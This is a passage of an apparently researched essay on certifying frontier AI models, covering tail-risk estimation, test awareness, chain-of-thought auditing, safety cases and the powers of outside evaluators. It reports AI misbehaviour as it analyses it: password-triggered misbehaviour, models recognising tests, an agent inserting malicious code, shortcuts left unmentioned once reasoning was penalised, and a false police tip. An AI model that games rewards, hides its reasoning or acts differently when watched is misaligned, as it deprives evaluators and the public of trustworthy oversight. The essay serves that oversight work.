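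Suppose four runs give (a, b) = (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), and the target output appears when a + b is above 6. None of the four runs reaches 6, but pairing every a with every b gives 16 combinations, one of which does (4 + 4), so the estimate is 1/16. This assumes that a and b are independent. In these four runs they are uncorrelated, but one is always zero when the other is not. If that is always true, the real probability is zero.

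Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a use for the other approach, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the output. That may be infeasible if a model misbehaves only after a secret password. Their experiments are far from certification, because harm usually takes more than one token and users don't choose each word independently of the others.

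Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the methods often returned zero, and that Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true answers, which an assessor would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare output in stages, much as subset simulation does. It was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. An authority worried about catastrophes would usually prefer an estimator with that tendency.

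*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to larger models. It draws the samples from an unsafe version of the model, created by altering the model's internal numbers. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights. The paper also shows that a single answer reveals little about this risk. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Rewording one request raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, so a test with one wording per request could miss most of the risk.

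An outside assessor may not have access to a model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only the model's replies. They apply subset simulation to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate how often artificial prompts cause extremely long replies. They warn that the results do not estimate how often this happens in actual use. Estimating that would again require the operational profile, which the developer knows only for past use.

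### Whether good behaviour carries over

If nobody can test every use, the developer has to argue that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations. The effects of alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, sometimes do carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is different from acting. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

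An authority that saw only the test score could not distinguish these outcomes. It therefore needs to know what the developer trained on, and needs audits that look nothing like that training. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This makes a broad certificate for "good character" hard to defend.

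Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the tip. In one set of extreme scenarios, the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its real behaviour.

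Experts can disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. Brinsa describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, and newer Claude models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubted that test awareness explained the difference, but AISI found this unclear because the newer models talk about being evaluated far more often. AISI's caution seems right for a certifier, since the applicant has to show that the improvement is real. Replaying ordinary conversations helps, because models mistake the replays for tests about as rarely as they mistake real conversations for tests, but ordinary conversations contain few extreme situations.

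### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an auditor can check this reasoning for intentions that the final answer leaves out. A tamper-evident log would let the auditor confirm that nobody has edited the text, but not that the text reflects what caused the model's behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement while missing a larger share of the shortcuts. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An authority could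 prohibit such penalties as a condition of approval and ask for training records that show whether the developer complied.

A model's written reasoning can mislead even when nobody has penalised it. According to Brinsa, Anthropic first explained a series of break-ins by its models as mistakes, because the models had written that they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic decided that it had relied too much on those statements, since the models had explained away considerable evidence that the targets were real. An auditor should treat written reasoning as a claim to check against a separate log of what the agent did.

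Someone also has to read the records. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to the police department's account in Search Engine Journal. The police could confirm the tip from their own website's records, much as San Francisco could count its calls to Waymo's hotline.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models already publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a report in which Anthropic rated the risk of harm from actions Claude takes largely by itself as low but not negligible.

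Such an argument can rest on the claim that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would stop it, or that it would not try. Inability becomes harder to claim as models improve. The claim that a model would not try depends on good behaviour in tests carrying over to real use, and the evidence for that is mixed. Controls are the best support for now because an assessor can test them against a model that is trying to get past them.

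The argument also has to cover every place where people use the model. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, left out the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since changed its assessment of that month's risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was honest to publish the correction, but without numbers, outsiders can't tell how large it is. An assessor who compared the report with a full list of systems with access to the models might have found the gap before publication.

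### Who can look inside, and who can say no

Outside assessors now work within two of the leading AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The table compares these arrangements with the FAA's powers.

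| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The company's consent | The company's consent | Law |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Any inspection or test needed to check compliance |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | The FAA decides, within laws that protect trade secrets |
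| Power over release | None announced | None announced | Can refuse, suspend or revoke a certificate |

The right to publish without a veto is valuable because it lets an assessor warn the public about a product it cannot stop. Redactions could still remove details readers need, so each report should at least mark each cut the company made and explain the reason for it. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a supervisor that can give the bank orders.

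Companies that give evaluators access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of a frontier release. Anthropic has not explained why. Governments have at least begun to require some reporting after incidents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that American officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties.

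Legal powers do not guarantee a good assessment. The FAA left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and grounded the aircraft in 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people. But the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country without Boeing's consent. Neither METR nor OpenAI's assessors have comparable power over a model.

### Whether to call any of this certification

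Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called in October 2026 for a certification process that keeps up with the technology. One argument for using the term "certification" now is that it has never required complete knowledge. Authorities approve driverless cars for cities whose hazards nobody can fully list, and they manage the unlisted hazards with limits, staged launches and monitoring. A formal certificate would also require someone other than the developer to decide. Brinsa argues that when the developer and an outside evaluator disagree about what the same evidence shows, the developer's interpretation now prevails by default.

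The argument against is that today's assessments lack most of what a certificate requires. Assessors apply no common pass mark, they have no power to refuse under the companies' agreements, and a general-purpose model has no stated use. A customer who hears that a model is "certified" may assume that someone has checked it for the customer's purpose, as an airline can with a certified engine.

The second argument is stronger for general-purpose models, and "independent assessment" describes the current work on them more accurately than "certification" does. But "certification" can fit a narrow agent. Brinsa proposes approving a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, and reopening the approval when any of these changes, even if the weights stay the same. An authority could certify the refund agent on those terms. If the shop then gave the agent a web browser,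 the certificate would lapse until someone had tested the new combination.
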